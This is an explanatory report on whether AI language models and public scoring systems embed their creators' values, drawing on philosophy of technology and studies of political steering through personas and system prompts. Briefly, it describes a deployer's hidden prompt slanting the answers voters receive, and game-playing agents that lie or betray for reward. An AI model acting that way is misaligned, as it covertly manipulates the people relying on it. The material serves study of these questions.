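# Whether AI systems embed their creators' values, and what that means for democratic use

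## What it means for an AI system to embed values

The debate over embedded values in artificial intelligence (AI) is about whether AI systems carry the values of the people who build and run them, or are neutral instruments whose users alone are responsible for the results. It covers two kinds of system. A large language model learns from vast amounts of text and writes replies to what a user types. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are products built on these models. A scoring system gives each person or case a number that officials act on, such as the estimated chance that a benefit claim contains an error.

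The developer is the organisation that trains a model. The deployer is the organisation that puts it to use, such as a company that runs a customer-service chatbot or a city that uses a model to screen benefit claims. One organisation can be both, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT. In this report, "creators" means developers and deployers.

The values embedded in an AI system matter more when it is used in elections, public administration or civic life. Public bodies owe citizens equal treatment, voters need to form their opinions without someone covertly steering them, and whoever has power over how citizens are treated or how voters form opinions should answer to the public for it. A developer whose chatbot reaches millions of voters has some of this power without having been elected.

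### Trace, intention and tendency

A value is something that a person or group treats as good and worth promoting, such as privacy, economic growth or equality. Values show most clearly in answers to questions that call for judgement. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) contrast the factual question "What is the current immigration rate?" with "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", which has no factual answer. They ask a model 50 judgement questions on each of 11 topics, repeating each question five times, and define the model's value on a topic as the average probability that its answers support, stay neutral on or oppose the position at issue. This is a thin notion of value, because it describes a pattern in text and does not require the model to believe anything.

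"AI embeds its creators' values" can mean at least three things, and people who argue about it do not always mean the same one.

Saying that an AI system embeds its creators' values can mean that their choices affected its outputs, so that different choices would have led to different answers or decisions. This is almost always true, but it proves little, because a choice can affect outputs without giving them any value content. For example, starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, one cause was the training of a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT, during which the company unknowingly gave high rewards to metaphors about creatures. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* adds that the Nerdy setting produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions,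 and that the habit spread to other settings. OpenAI's choice caused this, but nobody there intended it, and it didn't promote anything that anyone considered good.

The phrase can also mean that the creators intended the system to serve some value. Evidence of that intention comes from what they wrote down, what they rewarded in training and what they told their customers. The system may still fail to serve that value. For example, a developer may want a chatbot to protect users' privacy but release one that leaks their data.

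Embedding a value can also mean that the system's ordinary use tends to promote or set back that value, whether or not anyone wanted it to. This is the plain sense of the term, though some philosophers add that the designers must have intended the effect. Only observing the system in use can establish such a tendency, and the designers' intentions are at best a clue to it.

An AI system embeds its creators' values only if its creators hold those values. A model might lean towards a view that came from the people who wrote its training text and that most of the developer's staff reject. The model would then embed a value, but it would be odd to call that value the developer's. Whether the developer is responsible for leaving it in place is a separate question.

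### The choices in a language model

Developers build language models in stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts, lists these as data collection, pretraining, post-training, integration with other software, release, and later updates. During pretraining, which takes weeks or months, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the model's internal connections in response to its errors. The resulting base model can continue a text plausibly but does not yet behave like an assistant.

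The developer's main choice at this stage is which text to train the model on. Most companies don't disclose this, but *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole process used by the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit. The team started with more than nine trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). They used software to sort the web pages into 24 topics, including politics, and to give each page a quality score. They had trained the scoring software with chatbot conversations, answers to instructions and simple explanations as examples of good text, and a sample of general web pages as examples of bad text. "Quality" therefore meant something like resemblance to a helpful reply. To decide how much of each topic to include, the team trained many small models on different mixtures and chose the mixture with the best predicted average score on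 a set of test tasks. It had a far larger share of science, mathematics and software than the web does. Within each topic, the team then repeated the best pages and dropped the worst. In one published example, they removed the bottom 40% and included the top 5% seven times.

In this procedure, the developer decided what a good page looks like and which tests count, though nobody picked a political side. When the team substituted tests that stressed coding or mathematics, the procedure produced a different data mixture. It is hard to tell from the mixture how far such choices affect a model's politics, since political text is a small part of it. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, classed roughly one document in twenty in their samples of pretraining data as leaning left or right.

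Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. The developer usually starts by training the model on requests paired with good answers. Bhatia and colleagues trained one base model, Meta's Llama-3-3B, separately on two popular sets of examples. WildChat consists of real conversations between people and GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. Alpaca consists of exercises that a language model generated. On immigration, training on WildChat raised the average probability of a neutral answer by 0.38. Training on Alpaca changed that figure by only 0.01 but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. The researchers suspect that WildChat passed on GPT-3.5's tendency to decline to take sides. If so, the new model became more neutral on immigration because of training data from another developer's model, without anyone having to decide that it should.

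In the next stage of training, people score or compare answers, and the model is trained to make the kinds of answer they prefer more likely. Training on standard sets of ratings changed stances little in Bhatia and colleagues' models, because the preferred and rejected answers mostly expressed the same values. Stances did shift when the researchers built pairs that differed in values. It also matters who does the rating. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to score answers to prompts about gender. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, and conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did. Models tuned on different groups' scores then differed by about three to five percentage points. The method of combining the ratings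 had more influence, although a company would not normally list it among its values. Keeping the raters' disagreements in the data reduced toxicity by about 53% more than taking a majority vote did.

Developers can also write principles down and train the model to follow them, as in Constitutional AI. Ali and colleagues object that fixed principles bypass human disagreement and may impose a narrow set of values. That worry seems fair, but unlike thousands of ratings, a written list records the developer's intention, and outsiders can argue with it if the developer publishes it.

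The developer makes all of these choices. The deployer usually influences the model through the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message and that takes priority over it. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers and deployers can each add a system prompt. A developer's might ask for a helpful assistant, and a deployer's might add that recipes must be healthy. A user who asks what to cook then gets healthy recipes without knowing why. Users rarely see either prompt, and deployers often cannot see the developer's. (OpenAI's documents call the deployer the "developer".) Neumann and colleagues gave six commercial models 50 descriptions of people, such as "conservative" or "union leader", and placed them either in the system prompt or in the user's message. The wording was the same, but all six models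 described social groups with more bias when the information was in the system prompt.

Many chatbots also search the web before they reply. The developer decides which index its own product searches, which sites to trust or block, and how many results the model receives. A deployer can often confine a chatbot to chosen documents, such as a city's own web pages. Memory is the last point where values can enter. A chatbot that stores details from earlier conversations can tailor its answers to the user, so two voters who ask the same question may get different replies. The developer designs the memory and the deployer may switch it on, but the user supplies most of its contents. An outside test from an account with no history will miss its influence.

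### The choices in a scoring system

A scoring system involves fewer steps, and its value choices tend to look like technical settings. If a city hires a contractor to train a model that screens claims for housing benefit, the city is the deployer and the contractor is the developer, though some public bodies do both jobs.

The city and the developer have to agree on what the score predicts. The city wants to find fraud, but its files record overpayments found by inspectors, which include honest mistakes and the office's own errors. If the developer trains the model on overpayments, it will give high scores to people who struggle with forms as well as to people who commit fraud. The records the city supplies also show outcomes only for inspected claims. If inspectors spent years on two neighbourhoods, the files will hold many errors from those neighbourhoods and few from anywhere else, whatever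 the true rates are. The developer then selects the inputs from the data the city holds. Even if it leaves out nationality, postcode or household size can partly stand in for it.

The deployer normally sets the cut-off, the score above which the system flags a claim. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 claims contain a serious error. With a high cut-off, the system might flag 300 claims, of which 100 contain a serious error and 200 are false positives, or wrongly flagged claims. With a lower cut-off, it might flag 1,000, of which 160 contain a serious error and 840 are false positives. The lower cut-off finds 60 more errors but wrongly flags 640 more households, between ten and eleven for each additional error. A better model would wrongly flag fewer households for each error it found, but someone at the city must still decide how many are acceptable, which is a judgement about how to weigh public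 money against disturbing people who did nothing wrong.

The judgement depends heavily on what happens to the people flagged, which the deployer also chooses. If an official calls to offer help with the form, eleven needless calls do little harm. If the city uses the same model and cut-off to stop payments until an investigation ends, eleven households may miss their rent.

### Neutrality of intention, procedure and effect

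People who want AI to be neutral usually want it not to favour one side of a dispute, which can also mean several things. The distinctions between these meanings come from a debate about the state. In *Liberal Neutrality* (2012), the political philosopher Alan Patten distinguishes between the intentions behind a policy, how it treats rival ways of life, and how it affects their success. His "treatment" is close to what most people would call procedure, meaning whether the same rules and help apply to every side.

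A policy can be neutral in intention but not in procedure. For example, a government might grant privileges to the majority's church purely to strengthen the state's authority. The intention is neutral because no minister has to believe the church's teaching, but the state still favors one religion over the others. Almost no policy, however, can be neutral in its effects. Patten points out that even basic liberties make it harder for dull and unpopular ways of life to flourish.

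Listing candidates alphabetically on a ballot is a neutral procedure with unequal effects. Officials apply the same rule to everyone and need not intend to help anyone, but candidates at the top tend to gain. Freeder, de Benedictis-Kessner and Bernhard (2025), in *Alphabet Soup*, examined more than 29,000 local elections in California, where a random draw decides the order. They found that first place raised the chance of winning by just under 2.5 percentage points for white men and by almost nine for non-white women. Some candidates in California's 1998 general election lost votes by appearing first, according to research cited in MIT Election Lab's *Ballot order effects*. California's Supreme Court nevertheless held alphabetical order unconstitutional, and the state now draws a random alphabet for each election. This gives every candidate the same chance of being listed first, but does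 not remove the advantage of that position.

The same gaps between intent, treatment and effect occur in AI. A developer may not want to help any political party, and may apply the same instructions to questions about all of them, yet the answers may still move voters towards one. A city can apply the same cut-off to every claimant and find that most of the people it investigates live in one part of town. In both cases, showing that the intent was good doesn't answer the complaint about unequal effects, though those effects are not proof of bad intent.

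Philosophers also dispute whether a state should be neutral about how people live. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy*, defenders of neutrality argue that because reasonable citizens disagree about how to live, a state that respects them must justify its actions on grounds they can share. Perfectionists reply that some ways of life are better than others and that a government may support the better ones. The case for neutrality applies to a city or ministry that deploys an AI model, but not directly to the model's private developer, which is not a state.

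## The case that AI is a neutral tool

According to the value-neutrality thesis, technology is neither good nor bad, and moral judgement applies only to what people do with it. Someone can use a knife to commit murder or to peel an orange for a starving person. The philosopher Boaz Miller reports in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* that most academic philosophers of technology reject the thesis, but that it remains common among technology developers and the general public. Its fullest defence is Joseph Pitt's 2014 paper "Guns Don't Kill, People Kill".

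### Pitt's argument

According to Costa and Andrade (2024) in *On the Neutrality and Values of Artifacts*, Pitt starts by defining a value as a person's or group's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, which motivates them to act. Pitt argues that only people endorse things and act on those endorsements, so values belong to people and not to artifacts such as bridges.

Pitt then asks where in an object a value could be. His example is the low overpasses that Robert Moses, the New York official, supposedly had built on Long Island so that buses, and therefore many Black and poorer residents, could not reach the beaches. (Historians dispute the story.) The drawings give the height of an overpass and the depth of its roadbed, and nothing about the height makes it a value. If Moses was a racist, Pitt argues, the racism was in his mind. The overpasses' effects don't settle the matter either,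 he adds, because bus makers might have responded by selling lower buses.

Even if objects could hold values, each would have too many to single one out. Many people help to make any object, each for their own reasons, and its users add more. A university's football stadium may mean prestige to the president and a future career to the players, while someone else thinks it has no place at a university. Pitt considers it arbitrary to pick one of these as the stadium's value. He also objects to the motive for looking for values in objects, since people who blame an object avoid responsibility for choosing to use it.

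Pitt mostly argues that even if objects embody human values, they embody so many that saying so tells us nothing significant. This modest claim is harder to refute than a flat denial that objects embody values, because an opponent has to find a value in the object and also explain why it matters more than the others.

The argument seems to fit a language model even better than it fits a bridge. A model consists of billions of numbers, and nobody can find a political opinion in any one of them. Those numbers depend on text by many writers, scores from raters who disagreed with one another, and decisions by staff with different aims.

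### The argument from flexibility

Language models also support the neutrality thesis in a way that bridges can't, because the same model can write speeches for and against a tax cut. Researchers have had chatbots argue for opposing election candidates. If the instructions determine which side a model argues, the politics seem to belong to whoever gives the instructions.

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) illustrates the idea with the game of 20 questions. Unlike a human player, who thinks of an object and sticks to it, a chatbot never commits to one. It gives answers that fit its earlier ones, and if the user regenerates the ending, it may name a different object that fits equally well. *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives* (2023) applies similar reasoning to values. It rejects treating a model as an individual with values of its own, and on this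 view a model has no politics until a context supplies them.

*Political Plasticity* (Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues, 2026) tested how far context can move a model's political answers. The researchers expanded an existing 20-question test into 200 yes-or-no questions, half about economic freedom and half about personal freedom. They gave each model a left-wing context and then a right-wing one. A model counted as "plastic" if its answers differed greatly between the two, regardless of where it started.

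The researchers first used the system prompt to tell the model to take a left or right position, and in a second experiment added stances on nine topics such as gun control and vaccine mandates. Most models' answers barely changed, including those of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The main exceptions were GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and a small Google model, Gemma 2. The researchers then put four example questions, already answered from the left or the right, in the user's message instead. This produced substantial shifts, mostly on economic questions, and the shifts grew steadily as the number of examples rose from one to nine.

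When the researchers reversed the questions as a check, so that "yes" now meant less freedom, most models moved further than before but in the wrong direction. Only Gemma 2 and the GPT-5 models still followed the politics they had been given. A model that has taken on an ideology should hold the same position however the question is phrased, so much of the other models' apparent movement probably came from the form of the question or memorization of similar tests. The last experiment mixed both kinds of question in six languages. The GPT-5 models moved on economic and personal freedom in every language, most of the others moved little, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 hardly moved at all in English.

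Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) found much larger effects from system prompts in *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, probably because they used newer models and fuller instructions. They wrote 12 political personas of 70 to 250 words and gave them to seven commercial models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-4.3. Each model rated 70 statements ten times under each persona and ten times with none, for a total of 63,700 answers. On a scale from 0 (authority) to 100 (liberty), the hardline authoritarian persona moved the average from about 56 to about 6. The persona explained roughly 88% of the variation in economic answers and 93% on questions of progress versus tradition, while the choice of model explained less than 3% of either.

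That is strong evidence of flexibility, but the percentages depend on what the researchers varied. They chose personas that spanned the political range, so the personas were bound to explain much of the variation. Bućan and colleagues point to an audit by Sakhawat and colleagues (2026), who kept the persona fixed, varied the wording of the questionnaire, and found that the choice of model explained more than 90% of the variation. The two results are compatible because the model matters most unless someone supplies a persona, which then matters more.

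Models also can't take on every persona equally well. When Bućan and colleagues asked seven models to take positions on two scales at once, all seven came closer to the familiar pairings of left with progressive and right with traditional than to the unfamiliar ones, though the questionnaire itself may have caused some of this. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, tested eight open models in 14 languages and found that most did not become more authoritarian when given an authoritarian-left persona.

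A model's size also affects how widely its political answers range. Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, gave 200,000 invented personas to seven open models. The personas' answers covered 14–35% of the political map in the smallest models and up to 49% in the largest. When the researchers added an explicit left-libertarian label, three of the four smallest models moved to the right on economics.

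Those studies all used questionnaires, which few people give to a chatbot. *IssueBench* (2025) tested models on something closer to ordinary use, about 2.5 million writing requests built from real conversations. It found that models could be steered to any stance on most issues, but that stronger default stances were harder to overcome. A user who shares the default therefore gets a suitable draft with less effort than one who opposes it.

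### The problem of defaults

When the user gives no political instruction, a model still has to respond, and the user hasn't chosen that response. With no persona, all seven models that Bućan and colleagues tested leaned progressive. Six also leaned left on economics, while Grok-4.3 was slightly to the right of the midpoint. The models differed greatly in how often they took a position. Qwen3.6 Max Preview gave the neutral answer 81.6% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite 6.4%.

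Developers can't avoid setting a default, just as a ballot has to list someone first. If they train a model to decline political questions, declining becomes the default. If the model always presents two sides, something in its training or instructions has determined which two.

A defender of neutrality can reply that a user who dislikes a model's default viewpoint can change it with a one-sentence instruction. This is a good answer for users who know which way the model leans and recognise their question as political, but a poor one for someone who asks for a summary of a housing bill without considering that it might favour one side.

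The reply also assumes that users control the instructions. Bućan and colleagues' experiment put the personas in the system prompt, and a deployer that did the same would be choosing the model's politics for its users. If a slant comes from a chatbot's memory of past conversations, perhaps nobody chose it. Flexibility therefore shows that a model's politics depend heavily on instructions, but not that the user gives them.

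Bućan and colleagues think a model's defaults matter less than the limits on how far instructions can shift it, because whoever writes the instructions can change a default, while removing a limit takes retraining or other changes inside the model. That seems right for a company building a product, but a voter who types a question into a chatbot and reads the answer usually sees only the default.

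### Miller's reply

Miller objects to the first step of Pitt's argument, which defines a value as something that motivates a person to act. Under that definition no object could embody a value, so the neutrality thesis would be true by definition. Costa and Andrade make the same objection, and Pitt himself said that a definition shouldn't settle the matter in advance. Miller prefers to define a value as anything that gives a basis for ranking some states of affairs above others, which leaves open whether an object can embody one.

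Miller also separates whether a value is present from whether people can see it. Some city benches have high bars between the seats that stop homeless people from lying down. Passers-by barely notice them, so the bars may meet less opposition than a written ban would. Miller places objects inside the moral and political order because their material properties, much like rules, permit some actions and prevent others. Pitt's example of the lower buses shows at most that effects are fallible evidence of a value.

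Under Miller's proposed test, an object embodies a value if its function is value-laden, it needs certain physical features to perform that function effectively, and those features have no other reasonable justification. Bars that stop people from lying on a public bench pass unless the city can plausibly call them armrests. A general-purpose language model is a harder case, because the same parameters that produce its political answers also help it write recipes and computer code. A narrower feature could pass, such as training whose only purpose was to stop a model from criticising one government. Miller offers the test as sufficient but not necessary, so a model that fails it may still embody values.

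Researchers can now partly answer Pitt's demand to be shown where the value is. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), whose work Bućan and colleagues discuss, found that political perspectives correspond to roughly linear directions in a language model's internal activity, which can be adjusted somewhat like a dial. But this only shows that the model represents political views, as a library does. A default that favours one view when nobody has asked for it is stronger evidence of a built-in ranking.

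Miller answers the charge that embedded values are trivial by arguing that objects last. Racial segregation was widespread when Moses built his overpasses, and they went on blocking buses after attitudes had changed. Making New York's subway fully accessible to disabled people would now mean digging up much of it. This argument is more convincing for government software than for a chatbot, whose system prompt a company can rewrite in an afternoon. According to Miller, 1970s computers that used eight-inch floppy disks still controlled the American nuclear arsenal as of 2016. A benefits office could easily keep a cut-off in its software long after everyone who chose it has left.

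### Systems that act for themselves

Pitt's argument relies on objects not making choices. In December 2017, the philosopher John Danaher wrote for IEET, a technology-ethics institute, that the thesis is attractive because there has always been a human to share the praise or blame for what a technology does. Technology that had its own preferences and acted on them would undermine that. He thought at the time that "we are almost there, but not quite."

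Swoboda and Lauwaert (2024), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?*, argue that artificial agents, meaning systems that pursue goals without step-by-step supervision, already meet Pitt's definition. An agent's goal is the state of affairs it prefers, and its decisions bring that state closer. The two authors say an agent embodies a moral value if it contains a model of that value which ranks its options and reliably guides its choices. A cash machine that shows customers their correct balance doesn't embody honesty, because it has no representation of honesty and only follows its instructions.

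Evidence for this view comes from experiments by Pan and colleagues (2023) with 134 text-based adventure games, in which players often gain by lying, stealing or killing. One agent had learned to collect as many achievements as possible. The researchers added an "artificial conscience", a language model that scored how immoral each available action was and made the worst ones less attractive to the agent. The agent then behaved better in 10 of 13 categories and worse in deception, betrayal and trespassing. The researchers instead gave agents built on GPT-4 a written instruction to behave morally, and these agents improved in every category except deception.

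These experiments show that designers can fairly reliably make a system choose in line with a value, but not that the system cares about it, and Swoboda and Lauwaert don't claim that it does. Pitt's defender could say that the values still belong to the people who trained the conscience or wrote the instruction. But if endorsing a value requires a human mind, the thesis is true by definition, which Pitt wanted to avoid. If it only requires ranking options and acting on the ranking, some AI systems qualify.

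### Who answers for the result

Pitt's worry about blame is the strongest part of his case. A chatbot can't resign, pay compensation or lose an election, so responsibility for what it does has to stay with people. But Miller points out that people can also claim neutrality to avoid responsibility, as when weapons companies say they merely supply tools. Harm doesn't always require a bad user, either. Danaher discusses David Morrow's argument that technology can cause harm by making ordinary choices easier. Industrial fishing equipment, for example, lets crews with unremarkable motives collectively overfish a sea. Danaher accepts much of this but thinks a fisherman who understands the problem and overfishes anyway deserves some of the blame.

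With AI, responsibility can be divided according to who made which choice. Someone who asks a chatbot for a misleading campaign leaflet is responsible for requesting and distributing it. If a deployer's hidden prompt slants the answers voters receive, the deployer is responsible for the slant. The developer is responsible for how the model behaves without instructions about what views to express, including any leaning the developer didn't intend but found in testing and left in place.

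## The case that designers build values in

A tradition in philosophy and computer science holds that designers' choices can determine who gains and who loses, whatever users later want. Its best-known text is "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" (1980) by the American political theorist Langdon Winner.

### Winner's bridges and tomatoes

Winner argues that technology can be political in two ways. Choosing one workable design over another can settle a dispute in one side's favour. And some technologies require, or at least strongly favour, a certain kind of political order. A state with atomic bombs, for example, needs a rigid chain of command to control them, however democratic it is otherwise.

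Winner's example of a deliberate choice is Robert Moses's low overpasses on Long Island, which Pitt later used to argue the opposite. Winner took the story from Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses. In *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, Joerges (1999) traced it to two conversations Caro had decades after the events. Sidney Shapiro, one of Moses's engineers, told Caro that Moses had instructed him to build the bridges too low for buses. Lee Koppelman, a regional planner, had measured one with a yardstick and found eleven feet of clearance at the kerb. Joerges found no earlier source for the motive. He also points out that American parkways barred buses and trucks anyway, that Long Island had a railway and plenty of ordinary roads, and that raising the bridges would have been very expensive.

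The historian Kenneth Jackson rejects the story too. According to History News Network's *Fact Check*, he cites the landscape architect in charge of the bridges' design, who attributed their height to cost. In Bunk's *The True Measure of Robert Moses (and His Racist Bridges)*, Thomas Campanella, a historian of city planning, writes that he had also long doubted the story, though he had little doubt that Moses was a bigot. But when he compared 20 original bridges on Moses's Southern State Parkway with 20 on other parkways of the period, he found that Moses's were substantially lower and concluded that Shapiro had told the truth.

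Those measurements weaken Joerges's claim that Moses did what any other parks commissioner did. But cost could still explain the low bridges, and Shapiro's memory is still the only direct evidence of the motive. The ban on buses is compatible with that motive, because a later government could repeal a ban far more cheaply than it could raise some two hundred bridges. The effect seems more doubtful than the motive. Black New Yorkers could reach the beaches by other routes. Joerges also reports, based on his correspondents' impressions, that few poor Black people went to Jones Beach even in the 1990s, when many more of them had cars.

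Winner's better example is the mechanical tomato harvester, which researchers at the University of California developed. Each machine cost more than $50,000, so it suited only large farms. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and about 32,000 jobs had disappeared by the late 1970s. Winner doesn't think anyone plotted this. The researchers wanted to make harvesting cheaper, and the machine they built favoured the growers who could afford it.

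### Bias without a plot

Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum applied similar thinking to software in "Bias in Computer Systems" (1996). They call a computer system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others. Occasional errors don't count, and neither does treating people differently for a good reason. Measurement alone therefore can't establish bias, because someone has to judge what is unfair.

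"Bias in Computer Systems" (Friedman and Nissenbaum, 1996) sorts bias by where it comes from. Preexisting bias comes from society or from the designers' own attitudes, and it can enter a system without anyone noticing. One source is benefit files that reflect where inspectors chose to look.

Technical bias comes from the limits of the equipment or from the way programmers turn human affairs into code. In the reservation systems that travel agents used, a screen could show only a few flights, and agents mostly booked from the first screen. Airlines therefore lost customers when a ranking rule put their connections further down.

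Emergent bias appears only after release, when the users or the society around the system change. The program that matched American medical graduates with hospitals dated from the early 1950s, when few couples graduated together. As more women entered medicine, more couples wanted jobs in the same city, and the algorithm handled them badly. Chatbots are prone to the same problem. If a new political party forms after a model's training ends, the model may describe the older parties in detail but give almost no information about the new one.

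The remedy for a bias depends on its origin. Better training files might correct the inspectors' bias, but covering the party that formed too late requires an update or a web search, since no amount of care in the original design would have helped.

### Van de Poel's test

The Dutch philosopher Ibo van de Poel set a stricter standard in 2020. On his account, a system embodies a value only if people designed it for that value and its proper use is conducive to the value because of that design, not by luck. He prefers "embody" to "embed" for the result of such design.

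A sea dike embodies safety. A badly designed pacemaker does not embody well-being, even if its designers had good intentions. A bread knife can be used to kill, but it does not embody killing, because nobody designed it for that purpose.

Van de Poel distinguishes between the values designers intend, the values a system embodies, and the values realised when people use it. If a system embodies the values its designers intended and still does harm, changing how people use it may be enough, but if it never embodied those values, the designers have to change the system itself.

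He also treats an AI system as more than its model, with five kinds of component: technical artefacts, human agents, institutions, artificial agents and technical norms. Suppose a city's election office runs a chatbot built on a commercial language model. The office wants it to be impartial in procedure, so that supporters of every party get the same help.

The technical artefacts include the web page, the servers and the store of official documents. Van de Poel counts an artefact's "use plan", its instructions for proper use, as part of the artefact. If the office changed the page's label from "How to vote" to "Which party suits you?", the hardware would stay the same, but the artefact might embody a different value.

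The human agents include the residents who ask questions, the clerks who handle complaints and the developer's engineers. People have values and can put them into things, but van de Poel thinks it's a category mistake to say that people embody values. People can also depart from their assigned roles, for better or worse. A clerk who notices that the chatbot gives one party's old address can correct it even if no rule requires this, or can be too lazy to correct it even if a rule does.

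Institutions are rules for people to follow, such as a rule that clerks must correct reported errors within a day or else answer to a supervisor. This rule embodies impartiality if the office wrote it to promote impartiality and following it has that effect. If nobody follows the rule, it may still embody impartiality but won't bring it about.

The language model is the artificial agent. Van de Poel warns that an agent that adapts can "disembody" a value its designers gave it, meaning that it stops serving that value. The model behind a chatbot normally stays fixed between updates, so the greater risk for the election office is that the developer will replace it with a version that answers differently.

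Technical norms are the software counterpart to institutions. The office could add a program that intercepts every question about whom to vote for and returns a fixed reply. The model can't override that program. A system prompt is a looser norm because the model may fail to follow it. Van de Poel suggests that designers may sometimes do better to build values into technical norms than into agents. That seems right for the election office, which can write and test a filter in a week but can't retrain a commercial model.

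A system can embody a value even if some of its components don't, as long as it serves that value because of the components that people designed for it. A chatbot built on a model with a progressive slant could therefore embody impartiality if the documents, the filter and the clerks kept the slant out of its answers. But the city can't learn whether they do from a developer's own test of the bare model.

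### How much evidence is enough

Designers who don't want to promote anything still have to decide how strong the evidence must be before a system acts. Rudner's *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) makes the classic argument that this kind of decision depends on values. Scientists accept or reject hypotheses, but no evidence ever completely verifies one, so they must decide when the evidence is strong enough. That depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. We would want very strong evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison, but would accept much weaker evidence that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

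Rudner's examples come from quality control, where the evidence has already been collected and someone must decide. *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) uses studies of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, to extend the argument to the earlier stages of choosing a method, characterising the data and interpreting the results. A benefits office faces the same choices. Before a model is trained on old files, for example, someone has to decide whether to record an ambiguous file as an error.

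For a system that flags cases, the argument leads to a general rule for choosing between two actions, which Jeffrey (1956) gives in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*. For each possible state of the world, the decision-maker subtracts the second action's value from the first's and multiplies the difference by the probability of that state. If the sum of these results is positive, the decision-maker chooses the first action.

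Let p be the probability that a benefit claim contains a serious error. If it does, flagging it is better than leaving it alone by C_FN, the cost of a missed case. If it doesn't, flagging it is worse by C_FP, the cost of a false positive. Flagging is therefore the better choice when

p × C_FN − (1 − p) × C_FP > 0

Collecting the terms in p gives p × (C_FP + C_FN) > C_FP, and so

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

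Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so an office doesn't have to express either in money. The table shows how three views of the costs apply to an applicant whose claim has a 0.3 probability of containing a serious error.

| Cost of a false positive | Cost of a missed case | Cut-off | Expected cost of flagging | Expected cost of not flagging | Decision at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.2 | Flag |
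| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Do not flag |
| 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 2.1 | 0.3 | Do not flag |

The applicant and the evidence are the same in every row. Someone who thinks a missed case is four times as bad as a false positive will flag the claim, but someone who thinks they are equally bad won't.

The formula also shows how any given cut-off weighs the two mistakes. A cut-off of 0.2 implies that a missed case is four times as bad as a false positive, even if nobody at the office has thought so. A programmer who leaves a cut-off at 0.5 has treated the two mistakes as equally bad. In the earlier housing benefit example, the lower cut-off is worth choosing only if missing an error is almost eleven times as bad as wrongly flagging a household.

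All this assumes that the probabilities are accurate, so that about 30 in every 100 claims scored at 0.3 contain a serious error. It also assumes that a mistake does the same harm whoever suffers it, although a suspended payment might get one family evicted and merely annoy another. The more basic objection is that the formula adds together losses to different people, since missed errors cost the public money and false positives harm households that did nothing wrong. Someone who thinks a city has no right to investigate innocent people just to save money would reject the calculation, whatever numbers went into it.

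### Reporting a probability and leaving the decision to others

Jeffrey argues that scientists need not make these judgements at all. How serious a mistake is depends on what people do with a hypothesis, and a scientist usually can't know that. He gives the example of a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. We might be confident enough in it to inoculate pet monkeys but not children, and we can't tell from the hypothesis "this vaccine is free from active polio virus" which is planned. He concludes that scientists should assign probabilities and leave it to others to act on them. By the same reasoning, a developer could deliver a score of 0.3 and let the city choose the cut-off.

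Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that anyone who reports a probability of 0.3 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.3, and that accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgement. This doesn't seem to hold in general, since I can be 30% confident that it will rain without first accepting a theory about my own confidence. But a scoring model's 0.3 does depend on earlier decisions of the kind Douglas describes. If the developer stopped counting honest mistakes as errors, the same applicant might score 0.1. So the city applies its cut-off to a number that already reflects someone's view of what deserves investigation.

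Choosing how to report a probability can also involve value judgements. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, accepts that critics were right to fault Rudner's argument but defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly because of the form in which they must communicate their results. Scoring software often shows caseworkers a red, amber or green label instead of a number, so whoever draws the line between amber and red has made much of the caseworker's decision. Better mathematics can't remove this judgement. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, argue that inquiry involves trade-offs that no formal method can resolve. The cut-off formula, for example, can calculate a threshold only after someone has decided how bad each kind of error is.

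Even so, Jeffrey's division of labour is a good one for public bodies. A city council can debate whether a missed case is four times as bad as a false positive, and voters can remove councillors who get it wrong, which they can't do to a contractor's engineer who set the ratio in a configuration file. The system still isn't value-free, but accountable people make one of its most important value judgements.

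The division works less well for chatbots, which mostly reply in sentences. Suppose a resident asks for the voter registration deadline and the chatbot has an 80% chance of giving the right date. It can give the date or send her to the election office's website. If a wrong date is nine times as bad as a needless referral, the formula sets the cut-off at 90%, and the chatbot should refer her. It could instead give the date and add that it is only 80% sure, which is roughly what Jeffrey would want. But few people would read a chatbot that gave a probability with every sentence, so the developer's training and the deployer's instructions largely determine when it answers, hedges or declines.

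### Values in the whole arrangement

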